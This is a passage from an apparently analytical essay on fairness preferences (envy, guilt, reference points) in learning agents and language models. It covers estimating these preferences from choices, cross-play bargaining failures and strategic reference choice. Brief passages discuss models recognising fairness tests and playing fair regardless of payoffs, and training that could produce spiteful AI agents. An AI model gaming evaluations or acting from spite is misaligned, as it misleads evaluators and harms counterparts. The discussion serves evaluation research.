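| Jiang and Lu's reward, with controller | 90% | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Inequity aversion narrowed the gap mainly by making the best-off agent worse off. That agent lost 0.53 per step, while the worst-off agent gained 0.04. An evaluator who looked only at inequality would count this as a success. The result may overstate the problem, because Jiang and Lu took the weights α = 5 and β = 0.05 from the earlier study, and those values suited other games.

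As shown earlier, such losses can occur even with an efficient reference point. Limiting α helps reduce them, and so does denying agents any action whose only use is to harm others. But denying those actions also removes the fines that sustained cooperation in Harvest.

### Policies that depend on their partners

A policy that is fair with the agents it trained with may not be fair with others. Two agents can have the same utility and reference point and still learn different conventions. If one pair in the running example learns to choose B and another learns to choose S, agent 1 from the first pair and agent 2 from the second get nothing in every round when they play together. Their payoffs are equal, so the fairness term doesn't penalize this outcome.

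Separately trained agents could fail similarly in Cleanup, though this too is an argument and not an experimental result. When one agent cleans and the other free rides, each agent's policy depends on the other's role. If two free riders from separate runs were paired, the river would stay dirty and no apples would grow. Stastny and colleagues did test separately trained partners, and one of their training objectives was an inequity-averse welfare function.

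Guilt makes an agent particularly dependent on its partners. Hughes and colleagues needed a whole group of guilty agents to keep the river clean, which they take as a sign that such agents are easy to exploit. An agent that learned to clean among other guilty agents could keep cleaning for selfish newcomers even after falling behind them, because the guilt term is zero for an agent that is behind. An envy term would lower the agent's utility in that case, but this would help only if the agent had learned a useful response, such as withholding its labour or fining the newcomers.

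## Testing what a trained agent prefers

A designer knows the utility used to train an agent, but the trained policy may follow a different one. Someone facing another company's agent, or a general-purpose language model, may have no stated utility to consult. In both cases, an evaluator can observe the agent's choices and infer which α, β and reference r would explain them.

### Estimating the weights and the reference

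An evaluator can calculate an agent's envy weight from the lowest offer it accepts, provided the evaluator knows the agent's reference point. Suppose an agent accepts 30 per cent of a pie and refuses anything less. If it measures from an equal split, its utility at 30 per cent is 0.3 − α(0.7 − 0.3), where α is the envy weight. This must equal zero, the value of no deal, so α = 0.75.

Now suppose the agent regards 40 per cent as its fair share. In the proportional formula it compares its 0.3 with two thirds of the other's 0.7, which is 0.467. The gap is only 0.167, so it takes an α of 1.8 to explain the same refusals. In general, a responder whose fair share is r and whose lowest accepted share is s has

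α = s(1 − r)/(r − s)

α would be 0.4 if the fair share were 60 per cent, and 6 if it were one third. Changing the size of the pie cannot distinguish between these explanations, because an agent fitting any of them would refuse less than 30 per cent of any pie.

An evaluator can distinguish these preferences by fixing the agent's own payoff at 30 and letting it choose the other agent's payoff. If both weights are positive, an inequity-averse agent with an equal reference point chooses 30, while one that considers 40 per cent of the total its fair share chooses 45. A selfish agent is indifferent, and one with Charness and Rabin's social-welfare preferences chooses the largest amount available.

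Changing contributions or payoff scales shows what an agent's reference point depends on. If the agent's fair share was 40 per cent because it had contributed 40 per cent of the stake, contributing half instead would raise the minimum share it accepts from 30 to about 39 per cent. An agent that always measures from an equal split would keep its minimum at 30 per cent. Payoff scales can be tested with a pie of 100 tokens, each worth 1 to the proposer and 2 to the responder. A responder with α = 0.75 accepts as few as 18 tokens if it compares payoffs, but requires 30 if it treats tokens as payoffs.

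Dictator games put bounds on β. When the sum is fixed, an agent should give only if its β is at least 0.5. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which a language model divides $100 and the recipient gets four dollars for every dollar given. This lowers the threshold to 0.2, so an agent that gives in this version but not in the ordinary one has a β between 0.2 and 0.5. It should give exactly $20, which leaves both players with $80. Giving $50 would leave it with $50 and the recipient with $200, so guilt cannot explain such a gift.

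An agent's choices can also vary when the same question is repeated, so analysts usually assume that it picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(U/τ), where a larger τ means noisier choices. An evaluator can mistake noise for a difference in the weight β. If agent 1 chooses between (4,1) and (2,2), it picks (4,1) 73 per cent of the time with β = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, and equally often with β = 0.6 and τ = 0.2. If (3,3) replaces (2,2), the noisier agent still picks (4,1) 27 per cent of the time, but the less noisy one does so only 2 per cent of the time. The evaluator therefore has to vary the payoffs as well as repeat the question.

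### Measurements on language models

In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game with pots of 2 to 10 units and whole-number offers, repeating each configuration 100 times. The model accepted almost any positive offer. They estimate α at about 0.454 from the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time, and β at about 0.542 from its average offer as proposer.

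The envy estimate of 0.454 is too high if Gemma accepted offers of 1 unit out of 10 in the largest pot, because an agent that accepts such an offer has an α of at most 0.125. The guilt estimate does not separate guilt from self-interest, because a selfish proposer that expects the responder to refuse less than 45 per cent will also offer 45 per cent. A dictator game would remove this selfish motive, since the recipient cannot refuse.

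Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated the weights from more varied choices. GPT-4o played 18 scenarios in each of 50 sessions, covering ultimatum games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. The games matched those in an earlier experiment with 112 people. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, report different estimates from the same design.

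| Who made the choices | Envy weight α | Guilt weight β |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B (Corazzini and colleagues) | 0.454 | 0.542 |
| GPT-4o (Lu and colleagues) | 0.035 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o (Chen and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| People in the games GPT-4o played | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Typical human range cited by Corazzini and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The size of the guilt weight distinguishes the models from people more clearly than whether guilt outweighs envy. Corazzini and colleagues emphasise that Gemma weights guilt more than envy, the reverse of the usual human order. But the people who played the same games as GPT-4o also weighted guilt more than envy, so the order depends partly on the games.

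GPT-4o's guilt estimate is closer to a lower bound. In the prisoner's dilemmas, a second mover who sees the first cooperate can also cooperate, which gives both equal payoffs, or defect and get ahead. In the game where cooperating sacrifices the least, guilt alone makes it worthwhile if β is above 0.08, and people cooperated 50 per cent of the time. In the game where it sacrifices the most, the threshold is 0.56, and people cooperated 15 per cent of the time. GPT-4o cooperated at least 90 per cent of the time in every game, which could be explained by a very large β or by a habit of cooperating whatever the payoffs.

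By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same games, except that they accepted offers in the ultimatum game.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in October 2026. These models are old by current standards. They completed 15 sets of simple choice tasks and played three repeated games: a public goods game, a game with a shared risk of loss, and one with a resource that could run out. The fitted utility includes weights on the other player's payoff and on the gap between payoffs. It also allows for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat actions, and random errors.

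Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave the other player's payoff about as much weight as their own in the simple dictator-type tasks, but almost none in the games. The weight on the gap between payoffs was near zero in both. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, these weights correspond to a β of roughly 0.5 and an α of roughly −0.5 in the simple tasks, and to values close to zero for both in the games. The negative α means that the model favors gains for the other player even when its own payoff is lower. An evaluator who used only the simple tasks would therefore have predicted far more generous play than the games showed.

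### Asymmetry and limited information

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied agents built on Gemini Pro. In one game, each firm i chooses a quantity x_i and earns x_i times the difference between its valuation b_i and the total quantity. If both valuations are 15, two selfish firms produce 5 each and earn 25 each. If they each produced 3.75, they would each earn about 28.1. The agents started at 5, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round.

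The agents still behaved symmetrically when the valuations differed slightly, but switched abruptly to selfish best responses when the difference was large. A fixed guilt weight β can produce such a switch, because under a linear penalty an agent stops choosing the equal outcome once it would have to give up too much of its own payoff. Yao and colleagues do not state the difference at which the agents switched, so the result does not yield an estimate of β.

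It is also doubtful that the agents used equal payoffs as their reference point. When valuations differ, equal quantities give unequal profits. The agents did not know each other's valuations and tended to assume these matched their own, so they may have aimed for equal actions instead.

In games with more agents, Yao and colleagues sometimes revealed only the sum of everyone's actions. The agents then behaved erratically, even though a selfish agent needs only the sum to calculate its profit. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have a built-in notion of fairness, since comparing agents requires knowing their individual actions, but confusion could also cause erratic behavior.

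Agents also need to be compared with people in groups, because two-player results do not show what happens when others can make a deal without the agent. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) say the evidence is mixed on whether AI negotiations resemble human ones. Groups of language-model agents could play the three-player games used in experiments by Schwaninger and by Breitmoser and Tan, which provide human results for comparison.

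### Training toward a stated utility

Lu and colleagues also used a utility function to generate training data. They drew random payoffs for the sequential prisoner's dilemma, calculated the best strategy under the chosen utility, and wrote out the calculation as a model answer. In most examples, the intended type of agent would act differently from other types, such as altruistic or inequity-averse agents. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 examples for each of two types: one that maximises its own payoff, and one that gives half the weight to the payoff it would get if its counterpart used the same strategy, which is the moral term described earlier.

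Neither type has any envy or guilt, so perfect training would bring both weights to zero.

| Agent | α | β | Moral weight | Intended moral weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | |
| Trained to be self-interested | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Trained to be moral | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

Estimated guilt fell in both agents but remained substantial. Both agents also failed in the ultimatum games, which were not in the training data, and the estimates don't show this. In the most unequal division, the responder gets 15 by accepting and 10 by refusing, so both agents should accept. GPT-4o accepted 54 per cent of the time before training. After training, the self-interested agent never accepted, and the moral agent accepted 2 per cent of the time. Training for self-interest made the agent refuse the larger payoff more often, as an envious agent would,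 even though its estimated envy weight was slightly negative. Evaluators therefore have to check the choices in each game as well as the fitted weights.

Training also changed behaviour in settings unlike the games. When two copies of an agent repeatedly set prices under instructions that encouraged collusion, the moral agents set the lowest prices and the original GPT-4o the highest. Chen and colleagues report that the moral agent's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and that its accuracy on a test of social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97. Its hallucination rate did not change. These results show that training on a few hundred examples can affect behaviour widely, but none of the tests measured how an agent divides a surplus with a counterpart.

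Chen and colleagues list inequity aversion among the utilities that could generate such examples. A designer would need to specify α, β and the reference point r, and favour payoffs for which the intended agent acts differently from both a selfish agent and an agent with a different reference point. The ultimatum game results suggest including several kinds of game.

Instructions in the prompt take less work but give less control. Lu and colleagues found that describing GPT-4o as self-interested or moral changed its average behaviour without making it respond consistently to payoffs. Abels and colleagues tested newer models, which followed extreme instructions closely. When told to care only about reducing inequality, the models had an average inequality weight of 0.98 in the games, against a target of 1. Intermediate instructions worked less well. Targets of 1/3 and 1/2 for the weight on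 material payoffs produced nearly the same estimates, 0.47 and 0.48.

### What these tests cannot show

A model may recognise the ultimatum game and give the equal split it has learned to associate with the game. Chen and colleagues propose drawing payoffs, descriptions and settings from a very large set, so that a developer cannot prepare a model for each test. They add that a model can be detected if it plays fair regardless of the payoffs. A model that recognises tests but also responds sensibly to payoffs would be harder to detect.

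The prompt's wording can also determine the result. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise the current round's profit, play converged to the selfish equilibrium. In the cooperative version of a bidding game, the prompt included an explanation that everyone would gain from low bids and advice to match low bids and punish high ones, so the agents cooperated partly because they were following instructions.

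Repeating a prompt does not reveal this sensitivity. Running 50 sessions with one model measures the randomness in its answers, whereas testing 50 people also captures differences in their preferences. Lu and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's α at 0.035, with a standard error of only 0.005, yet Chen and colleagues' estimate is five times as large.

An agent's choices when fairness lowers its own payoff are better evidence of its preferences than its answers about what is fair or what others would do. In the prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o predicted that 67 per cent of counterparts would return cooperation, but it returned cooperation itself 98 per cent of the time. People's predictions were much closer to their own behaviour.

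Fair choices can also be strategic. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) model a proposer that predicts what each responder will accept. It offers half to those it expects to demand half and a tenth to the rest. Among demanding responders, it makes the same offers as a proposer that always offers half. Yao and colleagues found that their agents' choices similarly depended on consequences. The agents cooperated for several rounds, then played a selfish best response in the last.

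### A test plan

Suppose an agent's specified reference point is equal payoffs, with α = 1 and β = 0.8. In the running example, this specification predicts the following for an agent that can take either role.

| What changes | Test | Prediction | Evidence against the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | As agent 1, choose between (x, 1) and (2, 2), with x from 3 to 12 | (2, 2) while x is below 6, then (x, 1) | A clearly different switching point, or none |
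| Role | As agent 2, accept or refuse (4, y) | Refuse if y is below 2 | Accepting (4, 1) |
| Reference | With its own payoff fixed at 2, set the other's | 2 | Consistently picking another amount |
| Power to refuse | As agent 1, propose a point on the frontier, first to a partner that can refuse and then to one that cannot | (2, 2) both times | Moving toward (4, 1) when the partner cannot refuse |
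| Visibility | Repeat the choice in a final round, with the partner unable to see who made it | No change | A less equal choice |
| Partner | As agent 1, play the simultaneous game with a partner that always chooses B | B | Choosing S, which leaves both with nothing |

The last row shows that an unequal outcome can be consistent with the specification, because agent 1 still prefers (4,1) to no deal.

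Scripted partners make failures easier to trace. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test 13 language-model agents in price negotiations with a simulated counterpart whose reservation price, urgency and negotiating stance are hidden from the agent but known to the evaluator. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible but differed in how much of the surplus they obtained, so the rate of agreement does little to distinguish them.

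Zhang and colleagues run the same negotiation under three information conditions to separate wrong beliefs from wrong choices. The agent has to infer the counterpart's type, is given the correct probabilities, or is told the type. A fairness test can vary what the agent knows about its partner's payoffs in the same way. If the agent divides fairly only after learning the payoffs, the problem is its estimates of them. If it still divides unfairly, the result is evidence that its α, β or r is wrong.

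The evaluator should write down the predictions in advance, reword each scenario in several ways without changing the payoffs, and fit the utility weights on some scenarios, then use them to predict choices in the others. The utility specification fails if it predicts no better than pure self-interest or a rule of always splitting equally. It is also useful to compare the specification with irrelevant explanations. For example, *General Social Agents* (2025) fits simulated people to six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games using efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion, and compares them with agents defined by their liking for a television show, taxidermy and swimming.

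How much error is acceptable depends on the deal at stake. With an estimated β of 0.72 instead of 0.8, agent 1 still prefers (2,2) to (4,1), but with an estimate of 0.6 it does not, because the threshold is 2/3. The evaluator should therefore check that all plausible estimates, across wordings and roles, lie on the right side of each threshold the design relies on. Chen and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the model, its prompt, its tools or its area of use changes.

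## What happens when agents hold different references

A shared reference gives envious agents at least one deal they all consider fair. Suppose instead that agent 1 measures from (4,1) and agent 2 from (2,2). Both references are efficient and come from familiar rules, since (4,1) has the largest sum of payoffs and (2,2) is the leximin point. Each agent also prefers its own reference to every other deal.

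### Where the acceptable deals stop overlapping

Give both agents the proportional utility and the same envy weight α. Agent 1 regards a ratio of four to one as fair, so it compares its own payoff with four times agent 2's. Agent 2 compares the payoffs directly:

U_1 = v_1 − α(4v_2 − v_1)

U_2 = v_2 − α(v_1 − v_2)

Neither formula needs a guilt term, because no deal in the triangle puts either agent ahead by its own standard. Agent 1 never gets more than four times agent 2's payoff, and agent 2 never gets more than agent 1. A guilt weight above 2/3 made agent 1 propose (2,2) when it measured from equal payoffs, but no guilt weight can do that when it measures from (4,1).

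An agent accepts a deal if its utility is at least zero, the value of no deal. On the frontier, where v_2 = 3 − v_1/2, this gives two limits:

- Agent 1 accepts deals with v_1 of at least 12α/(1 + 3α).
- Agent 2 accepts deals with v_1 of at most 6(1 + α)/(1 + 3α).

| α | Lowest v_1 agent 1 accepts | Highest v_1 agent 2 accepts | Deals both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 4 | The whole frontier |
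| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | v_1 from 2.4 to 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.82 | 3.18 | v_1 from 2.82 to 3.18 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Only (3, 1.5) |
| 2 | 3.43 | 2.57 | None |

At α = 1, the fair coin's deal, (3,1.5), is the only one that neither agent refuses. It gives both agents a utility of zero, so they are indifferent between it and no deal. When α is above 1, no deal is acceptable to both agents. Agent 1 would still accept (4,1) and agent 2 would still accept (2,2), but at α = 2 both refuse every deal with v_1 between 2.57 and 3.43, including the fair coin's.

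Agent 1 accepts a deal only if v_1/v_2 is at least 4α/(1 + α), and agent 2 only if v_1/v_2 is at most (1 + α)/α. When α exceeds 1, the first bound is higher than the second, so no pair of positive payoffs satisfies both. This is true of deals inside the frontier as well as on it, because both conditions depend only on the ratio of the payoffs.

With a shared reference, a high α has a milder effect. If both agents measure from (3,1.5), neither incurs a penalty there, so both accept it regardless of their envy weights. At α = 4 they also accept any outcome with v_1 between 2.67 and 3.33. Raising α further narrows this range around the reference but never empties it.

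How much envy it takes to rule out every deal depends on how far apart the references are. If agent 1's fair ratio is D times agent 2's, both agents will accept some deal as long as α is at most 1/(√D − 1). In the case above, D is 4 and the limit is 1. If agent 1's reference is (3,1.5) instead, D is 2 and the limit rises to about 2.4. When the agents' envy weights differ, the condition for (4,1) against (2,2) becomes 4α_1α_2 ≤ (1 + α_1)(1 + α_2). This holds whenever either agent's weight is 1/3 or less, because that agent then accepts the other's reference.

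At people's average envy weight of 0.533, from the meta-analysis cited earlier, a fairly wide range of deals would remain possible. The limit on the envy weight α can be much lower for learning agents. If they compare decaying sums of past rewards with γλ = 0.95, a lasting gap in rewards counts twenty times, which lowers the limit from 1 to 0.05.

Even when the ranges overlap, the agents may not find a deal that both accept. Without joint lotteries the only deals are (2,2) and (4,1), so bargaining already fails when α exceeds 1/3. In the simultaneous game, agent 1 then does better with B whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does better with S whatever agent 1 does, so both get nothing. A lottery avoids this only if it binds the agents, since the loser of the coin toss would rather have no deal. Bargaining can also fail because an agent wrongly assumes that the other shares its reference. With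 α = 0.5, agent 2 would accept deals with v_1 up to 3.6, but if agent 1 thinks they both measure from (4,1), it proposes (4,1) and agent 2 refuses.

Differences in references can lead agents to refuse deals out of envy when the references favour their holders. But if the two references were swapped, with agent 1 measuring from (2,2) and agent 2 from (4,1), neither agent would ever be behind by its own standard, so envy would never lead to a refusal.

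### Why references diverge

Honest designers can pick different fairness rules. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, observes that one agent may see an outcome as cooperative while another sees it as exploitation, even if everyone's payoffs are transparent. In his example, one side favours the Nash solution and the other favours Kalai-Smorodinsky. The two solutions coincide in the running example. They would differ if both choosing B paid (6,1), but the fair ratios would be 4 and 3, close enough that it would take an envy weight of about 6.5 on both sides to rule out every deal.

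Designers may also apply the same rule to different information, as when each assumes the other side's payoffs match its own. Or the parties may start from different histories. Gaechter and Riedl, who study bargaining over conflicting claims, trace many entitlements to past claims, custom or the status quo. They argue that such an entitlement works as a "moral property right" and influences negotiators regardless of their legal rights.

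These causes could shift references in any direction, but another systematically shifts each party's reference in its own favour. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides. The negotiators' judgments of a fair outcome tended to favour their own side.

An older experiment by Messick and Sentis shows how people can arrive at different references without inventing a new principle. Participants read that one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and said what someone who had worked 10 hours should get. Those who imagined themselves as the 10-hour worker said $35.24 on average, close to the $35.71 that equal hourly pay would give. Those who imagined the other person in that role said $30.29 on average, about halfway between that amount and the $25 that equal total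 pay would give. Both standards are reasonable, and participants gave more weight to the one that favored them.

### Self-serving judgments in a mock lawsuit

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested whether such biases stop people from reaching agreements. They paired 98 MBA students and randomly assigned each to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 suit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and had 30 minutes to settle. If they failed, a judge's existing award of $30,560 would apply, but the students did not know the amount. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees.

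Before negotiating, the students guessed the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy, and said what settlement they considered fair. In similar earlier experiments, plaintiffs' guesses had averaged almost twice those of defendants. Because roles were assigned at random and both sides read the same documents, the roles must have produced the difference.

Before they made their guesses, half of the students also received a short warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, along with instructions to list the weaknesses in theirs.

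| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of five-minute periods | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Across both groups, the guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not. Babcock and colleagues assigned the list at random, so the drop in failures is good evidence that changing how people judge their own case can prevent breakdowns.

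It is less clear that the students disagreed about fairness. The gaps in the table are between predictions of the award, and the award was also what the parties would get without a settlement. A plaintiff who expects a large award has a selfish reason to hold out. The students may have disagreed about the disagreement point, the reference, or both. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, however, treat the bias as a bias in judgments of fairness and attribute it to selective evaluation of information. They also report a field study of talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so the evidence is not limited to students.

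The people who write an agent's specification are in much the same position as the plaintiff or the defendant. A reference based on contributions is especially open to bias because, as the economist Gallice notes, people tend to inflate their contributions. Telling them about the bias is unlikely to help. In earlier work by Babcock and Loewenstein, disputants who learned about it expected it in their opponents but not in themselves, and they settled no more often. A company could instead have its staff write down the strongest case against their preferred reference before they finalize it. Babcock and colleagues tested this method only in a mock lawsuit, but it takes little effort to try.

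### Choosing a reference to gain an advantage

A designer may also give an agent a favourable reference on purpose. Suppose two companies that care only about payoffs each choose between a selfish agent and one with α = 2 and a reference that favours its owner. The agents can see each other's utilities and make alternating offers, and delay barely reduces the value of a deal.

| | Agent 2 is selfish | Agent 2 measures from (2, 2) |
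|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is selfish** | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| **Agent 1 measures from (4, 1)** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

Each company gains by installing the fairness term if the other does not, but if both install it, both get nothing. The choice of agents is therefore a bargaining problem with the same two efficient equilibria as the original game. A company that publicly commits first can secure the one it prefers. If the companies choose at the same time, there is also an equilibrium in which each installs the fairness term with probability 1/3. Their agents then fail to agree one time in nine, and the average payoffs are (2.67, 1.33), less than both companies would get with two selfish agents.

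Moderate envy weights do not remove the temptation. If both agents have α = 0.5 and measure from their own favourites, they agree on (3,1.5), just as selfish agents would. But agent 1's share grows with its own envy weight, as in Kohler and Schlag's formula. If company 1 raises α_1 to 3 while α_2 stays at 0.5, the only deal left gives agent 1 a payoff of 3.6, and any higher α_1 leaves no deal. Choosing α is therefore like claiming a share of a common sum, and setting it slightly too high leaves both companies with nothing.

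All of this depends on the other side seeing the utility and yielding to it. Hidden envy leads only to refusals, which leave both companies with nothing, as in the ultimatum game. A visible utility doesn't help against a counterpart whose policy is already fixed. Companies can also lie about their agents or change them later, so others may not believe a company that says it has installed such a reference.

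The other side cannot easily tell a strategic choice of reference from a sincere one. Company 1 would reveal a strategic choice if it used (8,1), which isn't feasible, but it can defend (4,1) as the division with the largest total. Given the experiments on self-serving judgments, its own staff may not know whether they chose (4,1) for that reason.

### Envy and spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse a more general form of this incentive. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it values frustrating other agents' preferences for its own sake. They worry that training could produce AI systems with such preferences even though no designer wants them.

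This could happen, for example, if spite works as a commitment device. An agent that wants to harm its opponent loses less utility when a conflict destroys resources on both sides. Opponents that recognise this will expect it to fight, so they will give in to more of its demands. Training that rewards the resulting gains can favour the spiteful agent. Macé and colleagues take this idea from evolutionary models like those described earlier.

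Two conditions from these models also apply to envy. The first is that one player's aggression makes aggression less profitable for the other, as in the game of Chicken. Environments can select for spite when this holds. The choice between the two companies above meets this condition, because company 2 gains less from a hard reference the more likely company 1 is to install one. The second condition is that agents can observe each other's preferences, as with envious agents in the ultimatum game. Macé and colleagues cite a model by Dekel and colleagues in which selection does not favour any concern for others' payoffs, kind or hostile, when preferences are hidden.

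Training can also select for spite even when spite doesn't change what opponents believe. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring agent in a group, an agent can improve its rank by harming the others. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest selecting agents by their absolute performance. They add that spite could also come from imitating people who retaliate at a cost to themselves, or from preferences that generalise badly from training. Their post is theoretical and does not test trained systems, so it does not estimate how likely these risks are.

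Envy resembles spite in that both can make an agent accept a loss in order to lower another's payoff. When agent 2 refuses (4,1), it gives up 1 and costs agent 1 four units. In the case of different references, the resemblance is exact. Since agent 1 is never ahead by its own standard, dividing its utility by 1 + α gives

v_1 − (4α/(1 + α))·v_2

This is the utility of an agent that simply dislikes agent 2's payoff. At α = 1, the weight on that dislike is 2, so even at the equal division (2,2), agent 1 would give up almost all of its payoff to take one unit from agent 2. Agent 2's dislike has a weight of 1/2. Using (4,1) as the reference instead of equal payoffs makes agent 1 four times as hostile at the same α.

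Envy and spite lead to different choices once an agent has its fair share. Envy then no longer applies and guilt may apply instead, whereas a spiteful agent still wants the other to have less. An evaluator can test for this by offering agent 1 a choice between (5,1) and (5,0.5), both of which exceed its fair ratio. A spiteful agent picks (5,0.5), an agent with a positive guilt weight picks (5,1), and an agent with envy alone is indifferent. If the reference is so extreme that no feasible deal satisfies it, the agent is always envious, and its choices among feasible deals cannot distinguish envy from spite.

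Envy also differs from vengefulness, which Macé and colleagues count as a kind of spite. An envious agent responds to the gap in payoffs, whoever caused it, while a vengeful agent responds to a perceived wrong. When agents hold different references, one can perceive a wrong in an offer the other made in good faith.

Reducing an agent's spite or envy may have a downside, because opponents may offer worse deals to an agent they consider less willing to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small for spite, since opponents may not notice the change or may already have committed themselves. The first reason is weaker for envy if the designer publishes the agent's envy weight.

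### Agents trained separately

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents with different standards meet after training. They measured self-play, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they meet partners from separate training runs. Two of their four games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins from a grid, have a single obvious way to cooperate. The other two are bargaining problems, one of which is the running example played repeatedly.

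The other is a bargaining version of the Coin Game. Two coins appear at a time. Both players must step onto a Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can take a Disagreement coin. Always collecting the Cooperation coin gives the largest total but benefits one player more. Under a standard that also includes equality, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take a Disagreement coin.

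Some of the agents used approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The designer first trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximise a welfare function, and then a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward. In play, the agent compares what its partner gains from each move with what the partner would have gained from the cooperative move. If it detects a defection, it punishes for a while and then returns to cooperation. The method requires full knowledge of the partner's rewards.

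Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions. The utilitarian one is the sum of the players' expected returns, V_1 + V_2. The inequity-averse one, mentioned at the start, is

w_IA = V_1 + V_2 − b·E[|e_1 − e_2|]

where e_1 and e_2 are the players' reward traces, as in the method of Hughes and colleagues, E is the expected value and b is the weight on the gap.

To compare results across games, they calculated how much of the possible improvement over disagreement a pair achieved under each welfare function, and kept the higher figure. In the running example, a pair scores 1 if both choose B, because that maximises the sum. They also score 1 if both choose S and b is large enough for that outcome to maximise the inequity-averse function. If they choose differently, they score 0. The score therefore shows whether a pair reached the best outcome under at least one of the welfare functions,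 but not which player benefited.

In the two games with one obvious form of cooperation, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly in cross-play when both agents had the same welfare function, and sharply when they had different ones. The cross-play scores in the bargaining Coin Game were:

| Welfare functions of the two agents | Normalised score |
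|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | 0.82 |
| Both inequity-averse | 0.95 |
| One of each | 0.12 |
| One of each, with the positions exchanged | 0.92 |

Stastny and colleagues do not explain the difference between the last two rows. A likely explanation is that an inequity-averse disadvantaged player sometimes takes a Disagreement coin, which it considers its due, and its utilitarian partner punishes this as a defection. If the disadvantaged player is utilitarian instead, it is content with the Cooperation coin, and its inequity-averse partner would have allowed it more, so the two do not conflict. This matches the running example, where swapping the references removed every refusal. Stastny and colleagues do confirm that agents in this game punished moves that served an impartial welfare function.

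In the repeated version of the running example, a utilitarian agent 1 and an inequity-averse agent 2 fail to coordinate even without punishment, because agent 1 keeps choosing B and agent 2 keeps choosing S. Neither gains from the mismatch, so neither counts the other as a defector. If they wanted to punish each other, they would make the same choices.

Stastny and colleagues also derive an upper bound on such pairs' payoffs when each policy belongs to an equilibrium. Agent 2's policy is part of the equilibrium at (2,2), so agent 1 cannot get more than 2 against it, or it would have a reason to deviate. By the same argument, agent 2 cannot get more than 1 against agent 1's policy. The pair's payoffs are therefore at most (2,1), which is worse for both than (3,1.5). When each agent plays toward the other's favourite, the bound is (4,2), which rules out nothing.

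Agents can end up with incompatible standards even if nobody gives them a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the separately trained pairs cooperated. In the repeated version of the running example, different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate, which an evaluator who looked only at self-play would have missed.

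The experiments probably understate how often agents with the same specification fail together. In the running example, Stastny and colleagues discarded some runs in which agents with the utilitarian welfare function learned to choose S. An agent from such a run would have failed with a utilitarian partner that chose B. Stastny and colleagues also selected training settings by their self-play results, which may make the gap between self-play and cross-play larger than it would be with other settings. The games are small, with two agents that cannot talk to each other.

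*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest for agents built on language models, in which a Game Master program reports events to the agents and scores them. The organisers first rank the submitted agents in scenarios that the contestants have not seen. The top five then play one another in a cross-play round that decides the winner. This contest measures how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners, but it does not isolate the effect of different references. To isolate that effect, an evaluator would have to give otherwise identical agents different references and pair them both ways round, as Stastny and colleagues did with their welfare functions.

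## Rules for reaching a deal across different references

If agent 1 considers (4,1) fair, agent 2 considers (2,2) fair, and both are strongly envious, they won't reach a deal. Lower envy weights would make a deal possible but would also weaken each agent against a partner that is merely greedy. A designer can instead keep the agent's reference and add a rule for dealing with partners that hold a different one. This rule governs the agent's policy. The results below are in payoffs v_i, which the agents' owners receive.

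### Agents that can follow several norms

The tit-for-tat agents that Stastny and colleagues tested each followed one welfare function. An extended version, called amTFT(W), has a set W of welfare functions that it is willing to follow:

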